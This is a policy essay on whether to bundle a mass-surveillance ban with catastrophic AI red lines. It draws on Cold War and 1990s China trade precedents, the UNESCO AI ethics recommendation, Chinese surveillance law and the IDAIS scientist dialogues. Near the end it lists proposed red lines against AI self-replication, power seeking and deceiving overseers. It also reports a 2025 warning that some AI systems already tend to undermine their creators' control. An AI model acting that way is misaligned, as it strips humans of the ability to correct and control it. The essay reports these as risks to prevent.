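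Human rights were covered in the first basket as well as the third. The first basket contained ten principles for relations between states. The third principle declared frontiers inviolable, the sixth ruled out intervention in internal affairs, and the seventh committed every signatory to respect human rights, including freedom of thought and religion. The states agreed to apply all ten equally. This was bundling in the sense used here, because Moscow could not endorse the list without endorsing the seventh principle.

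The borders were also hard to agree on. *Codification of the inviolability of frontiers principle in the Helsinki Final Act* (Sadigbayli, 2022) describes lengthy negotiations over self-determination, which had to fit with the principle that states keep their territory. The West secured a sentence that allowed borders to change peacefully and by agreement. Moscow still got most of what it wanted, and it had been eager to finish. At the January lunch, a day after the Soviet rejection of the trade agreement became public, Dobrynin urged Kissinger to help conclude the conference. Within seven months, the same Soviet leadership that had refused the rights demand tied to trade signed the one in the Final Act.

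The Final Act was much easier to sign because it created no legal duty. The signatories noted in the text that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. No president had to certify Soviet behaviour every year, and no benefit would lapse if Moscow ignored the seventh principle, on respect for human rights. Moscow could also answer any complaint by citing the sixth principle, which ruled out intervention in a state's internal affairs.

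But the Soviet bloc governments published the text at home, and their citizens began quoting it back to them. Activists in Moscow set up a group in 1976 to record violations, and others did the same elsewhere in the Soviet Union. In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77's petitioners demanded that their government keep its promises. The Center for History and New Media describes a widespread dissident movement that grew out of such petitions. The states also held follow-up meetings, where Western diplomats could raise individual cases.

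How much this mattered is still disputed. The political scientist Daniel Thomas made the strongest claim in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), arguing that the human-rights language gave scattered dissidents a common cause and Western supporters a reason to press their case, and that this pressure helped to end communist rule. Sceptics reply that economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to use force can explain the revolutions of 1989 without Helsinki. Arrests and exile had forced the Moscow group to dissolve by 1982, well before the political opening. Charter 77 is a mixed case, because it relied at least as much on two UN human-rights covenants that had come into force in Czechoslovakia in 1976 and, unlike the Helsinki accords, were binding.

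The evidence that activists used the Final Act is stronger than the evidence that it brought down any government. The first claim is probably enough for the argument about bundling. Moscow accepted the rights language because it expected to be able to ignore it, but its own citizens made ignoring it more awkward than it had expected. They often spent years in prison as a result.

### China's trade status, 1993–94

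As a candidate, Bill Clinton had accused President George H. W. Bush of "coddling" Chinese dictators. In May 1993 Clinton made China's trade status for the following year depend on human rights. *Executive Order 12850* set two mandatory conditions: renewal had to promote free emigration, and China had to comply with a 1992 agreement on goods made by prisoners. The order also required "overall, significant progress" in five other areas, including releasing political prisoners, protecting Tibet's heritage and allowing foreign radio and television broadcasts into China.

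The Soviet Union had been asked to meet a condition to gain trade benefits, but China already had them and stood to lose them. *Profits or Principles?* (Jarrett 1996), an essay written at the US National War College, puts China's exports to the United States at $31.5 billion in 1993, nearly a third of its total exports. It cites a World Bank study suggesting that losing its trade status might cut China's exports to the United States by 96 percent. American exports to China came to only $8.8 billion. On these figures, Washington had far more leverage over China than it ever had over Moscow.

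China made some concessions. It released several prominent dissidents, resolved the outstanding emigration cases, agreed on a procedure for prison-labour disputes, supplied information about Tibetan prisoners and stated its adherence to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Clinton concluded that China had not made overall, significant progress, but on 26 May 1994 he renewed its trade status and announced that human rights would no longer be part of the annual decision (Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference*, 1994). He kept the Tiananmen sanctions and banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition.

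Jarrett thinks the threat failed because Beijing never believed it. Under Bush, American diplomats could tell the Chinese that they needed concessions from China to defend the president's vetoes against an angry Congress. Clinton was unwilling to veto, so the danger to China was more real, but Beijing could see that his government was divided. In September 1993 he adopted a policy of "comprehensive engagement", and early in 1994 members of his cabinet led trade missions to China. Chinese buyers toured the United States that April and May with shopping lists worth billions of dollars. The heads of more than 400 companies in California, a state Clinton needed for re-election, wrote to him in favour of renewal.

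Clinton also said that no other country had joined the threat, that a great power would be reluctant to do even the right thing if everyone would put it down to foreign pressure, and that he needed China's help with North Korea's nuclear programme. That August the House defeated two bills to restore sanctions, by 356 votes to 75 and by 270 to 158. By 1998 the Congressional Research Service's *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status* described renewal as a largely settled issue.

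Clinton predicted that human rights in China would improve faster without the link. His critics asked what reason Beijing now had to improve them. Just before the decision, the GAO, Congress's auditor, had warned that dropping the threat could have effects on human rights that would be hard to assess. China's concessions were mostly releases of individual prisoners and procedural steps, which it could make without loosening its control over political dissent. Clinton acknowledged that the police were still arresting people for peacefully expressing their opinions.

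### When the demand sank the package

Only one of the three agreements failed because of its human rights demand. The Soviet Union gave up the trade deal in 1975, although the cap on loans had already made it less attractive. At Helsinki, it signed the whole text but kept arresting dissidents. China refused much of what Clinton asked and kept its trade status because he wasn't willing to revoke it.

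Premise 3 is therefore weaker in practice than it first appears. A government that dislikes one part of a package can sign without meaning to comply, or hold out until the other side drops the demand. Neither response helps secure a working surveillance ban, but both are better for the catastrophic red lines than the argument against bundling implies. However, China learned in 1994 that it could wait for the other side to give up its demand, and it may expect the same again if Western governments insist on a surveillance clause.

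The comparison can't show why Moscow rejected the trade law's demand but signed the Final Act, because the two differed in several ways at once. The trade law singled out communist countries, required public assurances and took effect through annual decisions. The Final Act applied equally to all 35 signatories and had no legal force. Moscow also valued the recognition of its borders far more than $300 million in loans. An outside condition was not enough by itself to make a government refuse, since China accepted the emigration test in 1980.

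There is less evidence on premise 4. Nobody knows whether a bigger loan would have brought Moscow back, because Congress never authorized one. The December 1990 waiver made up to $1 billion in credit guarantees available for food, but the Soviet government had already changed its emigration policy by then.

### How far the comparison goes

Trade status was a favour to one side. *Debate Around U.S. Foreign Trade Legislation as an Element of Détente* (Yungblyud and Ilyin, 2023) quotes Kissinger describing trade concessions as "a political instrument", to be granted when Moscow behaved well and withheld when it did not. Limits on catastrophic AI are meant to protect everyone, including the people who demand a surveillance ban. China would therefore lose more by walking away than the Soviet Union did in 1975. But Western governments would lose too, so Beijing could doubt their threat to walk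 away, as it doubted Clinton's threat. The arms agreements of 1972 are a closer match for the part of an AI package that deals with catastrophic risks, and they are the one case in which nobody tried to add human rights.

Moscow could also replace American trade with European and Japanese trade. China has no such substitute for the United States in an agreement on catastrophic AI, since American companies build many of the strongest models. China therefore has a stronger reason than Moscow had to keep negotiating, if it takes the risks as seriously as premise 1 assumes.

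Unlike the two trade conditions, a surveillance ban would bind the governments that proposed it. The Soviet government had noticed that the American demands were one-sided, and Brezhnev warned in his letter to Ford that it might start to raise the treatment of black Americans. An AI treaty that restricted police cameras in London and Chicago as well as Beijing would be harder to dismiss as interference, but also harder to get through Western legislatures. It would also require a bigger concession from China than the emigration condition required from the Soviet Union. Letting tens of thousands of people leave each year did not threaten the Soviet government's control over those who stayed, whereas a strict limit on surveillance would affect how the Chinese state governs its whole population. Compliance would also be harder to verify than it was for emigration, because foreign governments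 could count emigrants as they arrived.

Helsinki worked as a bargain because a declaration was enough to give Moscow what it wanted. Once 35 leaders had recognised the borders, little else had to happen. That limits its value to campaigners who want a single text, even though it looks like their most encouraging precedent. Catastrophic AI red lines depend on laboratories testing their models and inspectors checking the results, and a declaration can't provide either. If including surveillance makes the whole text nonbinding, the catastrophic red lines lose their legal force as well.

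The Final Act also depended on citizens willing to meet, collect evidence and publish it under their own names. The KGB needed informers and wiretaps to follow them. A Chinese group monitoring a surveillance ban in the same way would be watched by the cameras and software that the ban was supposed to restrict.

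## The UNESCO recommendation of 2021, which China endorsed

In November 2021 China joined every other member of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, in adopting a recommendation that opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance. Campaigners for a single agreement cite it as a precedent. Premise 2 of the argument against bundling holds that China would refuse binding limits on its own surveillance. The recommendation is weak evidence against that premise, because it isn't binding and the Chinese government has continued to use AI to watch people it doesn't individually suspect of anything.

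### One sentence in paragraph 26

A paragraph on proportionality in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) ends with the sentence "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." The sentence has no exception for the police or the security services. It also defines neither term, so it doesn't settle whether a city-wide face search for one suspect counts as mass surveillance. Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) argued that leaving other terms in the document undefined would let governments interpret them to suit themselves, and the same applies to "social scoring" and "mass surveillance".

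A few other paragraphs would give the sentence some practical effect if governments followed them. Under these paragraphs, public authorities should check whether a planned AI system would violate the state's human-rights obligations, and prohibit it if so. States that buy AI for law enforcement should let independent bodies monitor its effects, and privacy safeguards should address "concerns such as surveillance".

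A government that wanted to avoid all this could also find support in the text. Paragraph 11 accepts limits on human rights if they are lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate, and most governments would say their own surveillance cameras meet that test. Paragraph 46 requires respect for national sovereignty in the use of data. The document also covers AI only "to the extent" that the subject is within UNESCO's mandate, and a security ministry might say its work is outside that mandate. This last argument is the weakest, because the document lists security and policing among the areas in which AI raises ethical issues.

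The General Conference, UNESCO's assembly of member states, recommended that governments apply all of this "on a voluntary basis".

### How the sentence got in

The first draft came from 24 experts whom UNESCO's director-general appointed in March 2020. One was Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who directs the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, whose *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022) describes his part in the work. The experts served independently, so his presence isn't evidence of what Beijing thought. The surveillance sentence wasn't yet in the draft. Paragraph 26 of UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which went to governments that September, ends with a rule about life-and-death decisions and doesn't mention scoring or surveillance.

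Forty-eight member states commented on that draft, and UNESCO's staff revised it early in 2021. Government experts from 102 states then negotiated the text online between April and June. Someone added the surveillance sentence between September 2020 and the end of those talks, but the public record doesn't show who.

The text also became more explicitly voluntary over the same months. Russia asked for the words "on a voluntary basis". According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), several governments thought them unnecessary, since everyone understood that a recommendation was voluntary, but agreed to add them. There is no sign that anyone traded these words for the surveillance sentence.

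The negotiators, however, used the recommendation's lack of legal force as a reason to keep its language strong. Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation. A large majority refused, arguing that the document wasn't binding and that each country's laws would be respected anyway. Governments also agreed not to weaken the text on the duties of businesses much, because it was voluntary. They could not have made that argument when negotiating a treaty, and many more governments would probably have insisted on exceptions.

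The rapporteur's report names seven governments that put comments, concerns or reservations on record: Iran, Japan, Morocco, Poland, Russia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. China isn't among them, and none of the recorded points is about the surveillance sentence. The closest came from the United Kingdom and Singapore, which would have preferred the privacy language of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That language protects people from "arbitrary interference" with their privacy, so a government can defend an intrusion by arguing that it wasn't arbitrary.

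China's absence from the list is only modest evidence that it was content. UNESCO's report often mentions "some Member States" without naming them. Officials admitted afterwards that there had been "difficult conversations", according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), but they didn't say with whom. Still, putting a reservation on record was easy. Russia did it several times and then joined the consensus, and China could have done the same if the sentence had worried it.

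All 193 members adopted the text on 23 November 2021. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reported that Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's spokeswoman for the guidelines, said scoring and mass surveillance were invasive and infringed on human rights, but named no country that practised them. China agreed only that pervasive, AI-powered mass surveillance shouldn't happen. It didn't admit to any or promise to stop, so Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* went too far in describing the adoption as the first time China had agreed in an international forum to end such surveillance.

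UNESCO has little power to find out whether states follow the recommendation. Its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, said that it would ask member states to report regularly on their progress, so it relies mainly on governments' accounts of their own conduct. UNESCO also offers to assess how ready a country is to apply the recommendation, but only for "interested" states. Russia objected even to this, saying that evaluation wasn't UNESCO's job.

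### The missing American signature

The United States, which had left UNESCO in 2018, sent observers to the 2021 talks but did not adopt the recommendation. It rejoined in July 2023, according to Particle.news' *United States Announces Third UNESCO Withdrawal With Departure Slated for December 2026*, and two years later announced that it would leave again. The U.S. State Department (2025) objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine and to its focus on what the department called a "globalist, ideological agenda". Its stated reasons did not include the surveillance sentence. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, so the United States is still a full member in early December.

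Campaigners can fairly tell Beijing that it has already agreed to the principle, but they can't present the sentence as common ground between the two governments whose agreement matters most for catastrophic AI red lines, because only China was there to adopt it.

### What Chinese law permits

China has legal limits on cameras and facial recognition. Its Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021, three weeks before the UNESCO vote. Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only if they are needed for public security and marked with clear signs. Operators may use the images only for public security, unless the people in them separately consent to another use.

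A supermarket that films its customers to learn which shelves they stop at breaks this rule unless each customer has agreed. But the article allows the police to film the same customers to maintain public security. The law applies to state bodies too, but they don't need consent to carry out their legal duties, and they don't have to tell people about the processing if doing so would impede those duties.

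More detailed measures on facial recognition have been in force since 1 June 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued them jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. A business can't make facial recognition the only way for customers to identify themselves if another method would work. Nobody may install it in hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets. An organisation that stores the faces of at least 100,000 people has to register with the authorities. For public places, the measures repeat the earlier requirements that the equipment be necessary for public security and that there be signs.

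These rules restrict companies a good deal but the police very little. Unlike the EU AI Act's exception for finding suspects, the Chinese rules on public cameras don't require outside approval, a particular suspect or a serious offence. "Public security" is also a broad enough purpose to justify equipment across a whole city.

The two laws are probably a better guide than the UNESCO text to what Beijing would accept in a treaty, because they are binding and Beijing wrote them. They suggest that it would accept limits on surveillance, but probably only if its own police could set them aside.

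### What the police and other authorities do

Chinese cities had a lot of surveillance cameras when Beijing endorsed the recommendation. A 2021 report by the research firm Comparitech, cited by the South China Morning Post, found that 16 of the world's 20 most surveilled cities were in China. However, the number of cameras doesn't show how the footage is used.

Evidence about minorities is more telling. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) cites a December 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, which found that China was using large language models built for minority languages to deepen its surveillance and control of ethnic minorities at home and abroad. With such a model, the authorities can read messages that they would otherwise need a human translator to understand. If they monitor people because of the language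 they speak, rather than because they suspect them of something, this is mass surveillance in the sense used here.

The same government has signed statements in support of diversity. Wang quotes a joint declaration with France from May 2024, in which both countries held that AI must respect "linguistic plurality and cultural diversity". In July 2025 China and the other members of the BRICS group of emerging economies called for AI that respects ethnic diversity and for measures against discrimination. Such declarations evidently do little to restrain how the Chinese police treat minorities.

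Like China, other governments endorsed the UNESCO text and kept their surveillance. Computer Weekly cites a comparative study of Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Sudan, published the month before the vote, that found all six governments were using new digital technology to spy on their citizens illegally. It also mentions that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, unlawfully analysed British citizens' phone and internet records. All of these countries are UNESCO members, and none had to give anything up to vote for the sentence.

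### Social scoring was the easy half

UNESCO put social scoring and mass surveillance in the same sentence, but Beijing's interests in the two are very different. In *China’s social credit score*, an article for the research institute MERICS, Brussee explains that Chinese citizens do not have a "social credit score" that rises and falls with their behaviour, although many people outside China believe they do. The social credit system is fragmented, uses little digital technology and deals mainly with businesses.

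Some cities did experiment with scoring residents in the 2010s. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government, and Rongcheng planned to penalise littering and jaywalking. Official media criticised many of these schemes, often because they restricted people's legal rights or had nothing to do with credit. By 2019 the central authorities had made clear that cities couldn't use scores to punish anyone. Wenzhou introduced a scheme that offered only rewards, and in 2021 Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary and dropped the penalties. More restrictions followed in December 2021, a month after the UNESCO vote.

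So the ban on social scoring that China endorsed was close to its existing policy. In terms of the worked example on issue linkage, the harm *h* that this half of the ban does to China may be near zero. A negotiator who wanted some rights language in an AI agreement could ask for a ban on punitive scoring of individuals and might well get it.

Chinese acceptance of the clause on social scoring would be a small victory. Brussee asks why Beijing would build a score for the whole population, most of whom give it no trouble, when it already has covert tools for suppressing the dissidents it cares about. A surveillance ban would have to cover those tools, and accepting the scoring clause is not a sign that China would also accept the surveillance clause.

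### Other texts that China has signed or avoided

Later declarations give Beijing even less to object to. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed and China co-sponsored. It calls on governments to stop using AI systems that can't be operated in compliance with international human rights law. It doesn't single out mass surveillance or social scoring, so each government can decide whether its own systems comply. A second resolution, which China proposed that July, is about helping developing countries build AI capacity and contains no surveillance ban.

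China also signed the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The signatories called for AI that is ethical, safe and trustworthy, and listed the UNESCO recommendation among existing international initiatives, but they didn't repeat its sentence on surveillance. The UNESCO text is more specific than any of these statements, and it remains the strongest text on surveillance that China has endorsed.

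Beijing does not endorse every non-binding agreement. In September 2024 it declined to endorse a blueprint for the military use of AI that dozens of countries backed at a summit in Seoul, and neither China nor the United States joined the declaration at the next summit, in Spain in early 2026. Wang thinks China is often reluctant to endorse commitments when other governments convene the talks outside its preferred frameworks. China prefers the UN, which includes UNESCO. It might therefore be more willing to endorse the same surveillance clause in a UN text than in one that Western governments had drafted among themselves.

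Wang also cites as evidence China's failure to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This evidence is weaker because China is not a member of the Council of Europe and took no part in writing the treaty, so it could stay out without making a decision about surveillance.

Vague wording, such as an undefined ban on mass surveillance, seems to suit Beijing too. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a study of China's statements on AI at the UN in 2024 and 2025, identifies "the deliberate use of normative ambiguity" as their central feature.

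### What the endorsement says about a binding ban

On the most hopeful interpretation, China's vote shows that Beijing can accept language against mass surveillance. It could easily have objected and apparently didn't, and its conduct over military AI shows that it does reject voluntary texts it dislikes. But the sentence on surveillance was one of many provisions in a document of about 140 paragraphs, which also included much about development that China had reason to like. Beijing may have thought the sentence too minor to contest. If so, the UNESCO text is a modest example of successful bundling, though it meant giving up legal force.

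A second interpretation is that Beijing accepted the sentence only because it was not binding. The negotiating record supports this for governments in general, which defended strong wording by pointing out that it was voluntary. On this view, China would reject the same sentence in a treaty.

The third is that Beijing doesn't regard what it does as mass surveillance. Its laws describe public cameras as a public-security measure, and the UNESCO text doesn't define mass surveillance. A government that believed this could endorse the sentence sincerely, and could even sign a binding version if the term remained undefined.

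Negotiators could test the last two interpretations by proposing a strict definition of mass surveillance in a voluntary text. If Beijing opposed the definition, it would be worried about the label and not only about legal force. If it accepted the definition but resisted making the text binding, legal force would be the obstacle. Both interpretations could be true, in which case Beijing would resist at both points.

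Whichever is right, the endorsement shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Beijing would accept a binding ban. Beijing would surely have voted for a voluntary ban if it were willing to accept a binding one, but there might be, say, an 80 percent chance that it would have done so even if it weren't, given how many other governments with poor records voted for it. Learning of the vote should then raise that person's estimate from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

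The evidence on the other side is also indirect. Brookings' warning about a "cul-de-sac" was a forecast by American analysts. Chinese law shows which exceptions Beijing wants at home, and its treatment of minorities shows how it uses them. One can reasonably infer from all this that Beijing would refuse a strict, binding limit on its police, but none of this evidence is a recorded refusal, and UNESCO's account of the 2021 negotiations doesn't contain one either.

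Premise 2 is therefore probably true of a ban that defines mass surveillance, applies to the police and has legal force, but it is much more doubtful for weaker versions. Beijing has already accepted a voluntary ban that leaves mass surveillance undefined, and a binding ban on punitive social scoring would require it to change little. It might also accept a binding surveillance ban with an exception for public security, which is roughly what its own law contains. Including such a ban wouldn't prevent agreement on the catastrophic red lines, but it would protect few people from the Chinese police. Western negotiators would be poorly placed to object to the exception, because European governments have insisted on something similar for their own security services.

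## Red-line statements signed by Chinese scientists

Premise 1 of the argument against bundling is that Beijing would accept catastrophic red lines if other governments offered them alone. Senior Chinese scientists have asked for such red lines since 2023, and campaigners cite their signatures as a sign that agreement is possible. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, the scientists endorsed limits on catastrophic risks and did not propose a surveillance ban. But some also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose organisers give mass surveillance as an example of what to prohibit.

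### Five red lines from Beijing

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first dialogue near Oxford in October 2023. The participants recommended defining red lines that would force the shutdown of an AI system and all its copies, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They met again in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

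- **Replication and improvement.** An AI system must not copy or improve itself, or build others as capable as itself, unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- **Power seeking.** It must not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** It must not make anyone substantially more able to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the biological and chemical weapons conventions.
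- **Cyberattacks.** It must not carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- **Deception.** It must not consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The text does not mention surveillance, privacy or human rights. Its red line on power seeking limits the power an AI system gains for itself, so a police force that uses AI to gain power over the public would not cross it. The signatories described their list as "non-exhaustive" and said they would add to it at later meetings.

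The Chinese signatories included Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan (an outside adviser to China's cabinet), Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists three leaders of the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the chief executive of the developer Zhipu AI, and the head of research at ByteDance.

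They also agreed on how to enforce the red lines. Governments would register the largest models and training runs, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. International auditors would decide whether each country's rules met a common standard, and a country that failed could lose access to global markets. This is a demanding form of issue linkage because it ties trade to safety rules that foreigners would inspect. A Chinese government that accepted these terms would be going much further than premise 1 requires.

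The day after agreeing the text, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the group hosting the dialogue. The announcement does not name the officials or say which parts they liked. They could support stopping AI from building weapons without agreeing to foreign auditors, and the hosts had an interest in reporting a warm reception.

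### From Venice to London

Participants at the third IDAIS dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, warned in their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. They proposed agreements on emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and more research into how to verify safety claims by developers and states.

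At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists warned that some existing AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Earlier statements had described the danger as mainly a future one. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based group whose chief executive signed the statement, lists three requests: safety assurance from developers, global red lines on behaviour that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. The scientists also wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

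The Shanghai signatories had closer ties to the Chinese state than the earlier signatories. Two were staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that advises on policy and helps write technical standards. One of them, Wei Kai, directs its AI institute.

In April 2026 the dialogue moved to London and narrowed its focus to attacks by non-state actors. Yao and Zhang signed again, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories expected criminals and terrorists with few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow soon after. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted the agreement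 to be a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

A delay would matter most for models that developers publish openly, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek release models this way, so Yao and Zhang were endorsing a rule that could hurt Chinese industry, which makes their concern look sincere. However, the London text places fewer limits on states than the Beijing text did. The Beijing red line on weapons, from 2024, covered help to any actor, including a government, whereas the London text covers misuse by individuals and groups, which Washington and Beijing would both want to stop anyway. A surveillance ban would restrain the governments themselves.

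The London text also recommends that developers verify the identity of people who use the most dangerous models and monitor how they use them. To catch one person planning a biological attack, a company would have to scan requests from thousands of customers it doesn't suspect of anything. This resembles the city-wide face search for a single suspect. The scientists asked for "appropriate safeguards for user privacy" but didn't specify any. The drafters of a surveillance ban would have to decide whether it covered such scanning, particularly if the company passed what it found to the police.

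### Why the dialogues left surveillance out

The organisers do not explain the omission in their published accounts. The simplest explanation is that the participants met to discuss catastrophic and existential risks and did not think of surveillance as one. They also focused on how AI systems behave, which excludes a ban on how governments use systems that work as intended.

The wording of the Venice statement suggests that leaving out surveillance was a more deliberate choice. The scientists proposed that states "carve out" AI safety as an area for academic and technical cooperation, as Tsinghua AIR also reported. Carving out a subject means protecting it from other disputes, and surveillance would be an obvious dispute to exclude, but the scientists didn't say they had it in mind. Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed the statement, so at least one person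 with good reason to care about surveillance accepted a text devoted to safety.

The Western participants may plausibly have feared that their Chinese colleagues would refuse to sign, or would get into trouble if they did, but there is no evidence for this. The location of the meetings doesn't help settle the question, because the scientists kept to the same kind of subject in Britain and Italy, where Chinese scientists also attended.

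In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues, who include one of the Chinese signatories, criticised the Beijing list as somewhat ad hoc and proposed four red lines of their own. One would forbid AI from helping anyone to carry out mass actions that could endanger society without people's consent. They count mass surveillance among these actions and point out that IDAIS had not addressed this red line. All four authors worked at institutions in Beijing, so the subject was evidently not too sensitive for a Chinese scientist to raise in a paper on red lines.

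Their version would not necessarily constrain the Chinese police, however. The authors allow possible exceptions for actions with "societal approval", which could come from individual consent or indirectly from a democratic process. Beijing could say that its public-security laws provide this approval. The paper's main example of the danger is a person who takes control of every self-driving car and causes chaos, which is very different from a state monitoring its citizens under its own laws.

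### What people signed in the Global Call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* covers a much broader range of risks, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation, threats to security, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations". Its signatories want governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement, but the text doesn't mention surveillance or propose any particular red line.

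The ban on social scoring and mass surveillance appears further down the campaign's website, in the FAQ, where the organisers cite the UNESCO recommendation for it. They warn that the answers "may not capture every signatory's individual views" and that the campaign isn't focused on endorsing specific red lines. *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, a CIVICUS interview from before the February 2026 AI summit in India, also mentions the ban, so the example was there early on. The organisers have since updated the answers with events from 2026, so people who signed at the launch can't have read them in their present form.

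The same answers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". A ban on mass surveillance fits that description only if UNESCO's voluntary and undefined version counts, since there is little sign that states would agree to a strict ban.

Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng all signed the Global Call, as did four Chinese organisations: BAAI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). They endorsed a sentence about human rights violations in general, which is not the same as asking for a surveillance ban. Beijing has been willing to use such language for decades, and stated its adherence to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights during the dispute over its trade status in the 1990s. Zeng is the exception among these signatories, because his own paper shows that he supports some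 limit on mass surveillance.

### Seven domains become six

The campaign's organisers then held workshops to find out which red lines experts could agree on. One was the closed-door London meeting of December 2025, part of the annual Athens Roundtable conference. The Future Society, which organised the meeting and helps run the Global Call, sorted the participants' proposals into seven domains. The human rights and justice domain included the narrow clause against political surveillance, limits on collecting data about whole populations, a right to challenge decisions influenced by AI, and a ban on letting AI decide criminal sentences.

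The organisers later reported that six domains had come up independently in every workshop. The two lists compare as follows:

| Athens Roundtable | Later list of six |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety | Mass manipulation; children's safety |
| Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | The same |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | The same |
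| Lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| Autonomous control of critical infrastructure | No separate entry |
| Human rights and justice | No entry |

Critical infrastructure partly survives under cyberattacks, but human rights and justice has no equivalent on the later list.

Nothing the organisers have published suggests that they dropped surveillance to please China. Their list of governments and international bodies represented at the workshops includes the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, but not China, although it also mentions researchers from AI companies in "the East". The omission of surveillance may be explained by how they chose domains. If a domain had to come up in every workshop, a single workshop that didn't discuss it would have removed it, even if the other five had all discussed it.

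The Future Society's report on the Athens Roundtable comes closest to a political explanation. Participants thought that geopolitics limited the reach of red lines based on human rights, particularly given "non-democratic states" and weak enforcement. That passage doesn't name China, but the report does when it discusses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, where participants saw China's rivalry with the United States as an obstacle. Both of those domains stayed on the list. So did lethal autonomous weapons, although China has declined to endorse even a voluntary blueprint on military AI. The organisers therefore didn't consistently remove topics that Beijing might dislike.

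### The law that the six domains leave out

In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues tested the six domains against the 127 prohibitions they had collected from twenty jurisdictions. Nine of the twelve surveillance prohibitions fit none of the domains. Eight of those nine come from Article 5 of the EU AI Act, including bans on scraping facial images, on using biometric data to infer people's political opinions, and on live biometric identification in public. The researchers call this the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in their sample.

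The six domains cover 43 percent of all the prohibitions, compared with 54 percent for the Athens list, mostly because they leave out human rights. The researchers add that the gap is in the list of domains, not in the campaign's position, since the campaign still names mass surveillance as an example. One of the researchers, Caio Machado of The Future Society, is connected to the campaign, so they have little reason to exaggerate the gap.

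Negotiators who followed the six domains would leave out surveillance, the subject with the most legal wording to borrow, and keep several subjects with almost none. The study found one prohibition on AI help with weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive cyber capabilities. This is only a limited argument for including surveillance, because the existing wording comes almost entirely from the EU, and a law isn't more acceptable to Beijing because European governments have passed it. The study also left out rules on defence and national security, so it can't show how these governments restrain their own intelligence services.

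### What a signature is worth

Some of the Chinese signatories have much closer ties to their government than the word "scientist" suggests. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Fu, Yao and Xue as policy entrepreneurs, people who promote ideas to officials and look for openings to get them adopted. Academics in China often play this role, advising senior leaders and bringing them ideas from abroad. In February 2025 these three helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Concordia AI reported that an official from China's main economic planning agency confirmed that July that the association had government support.

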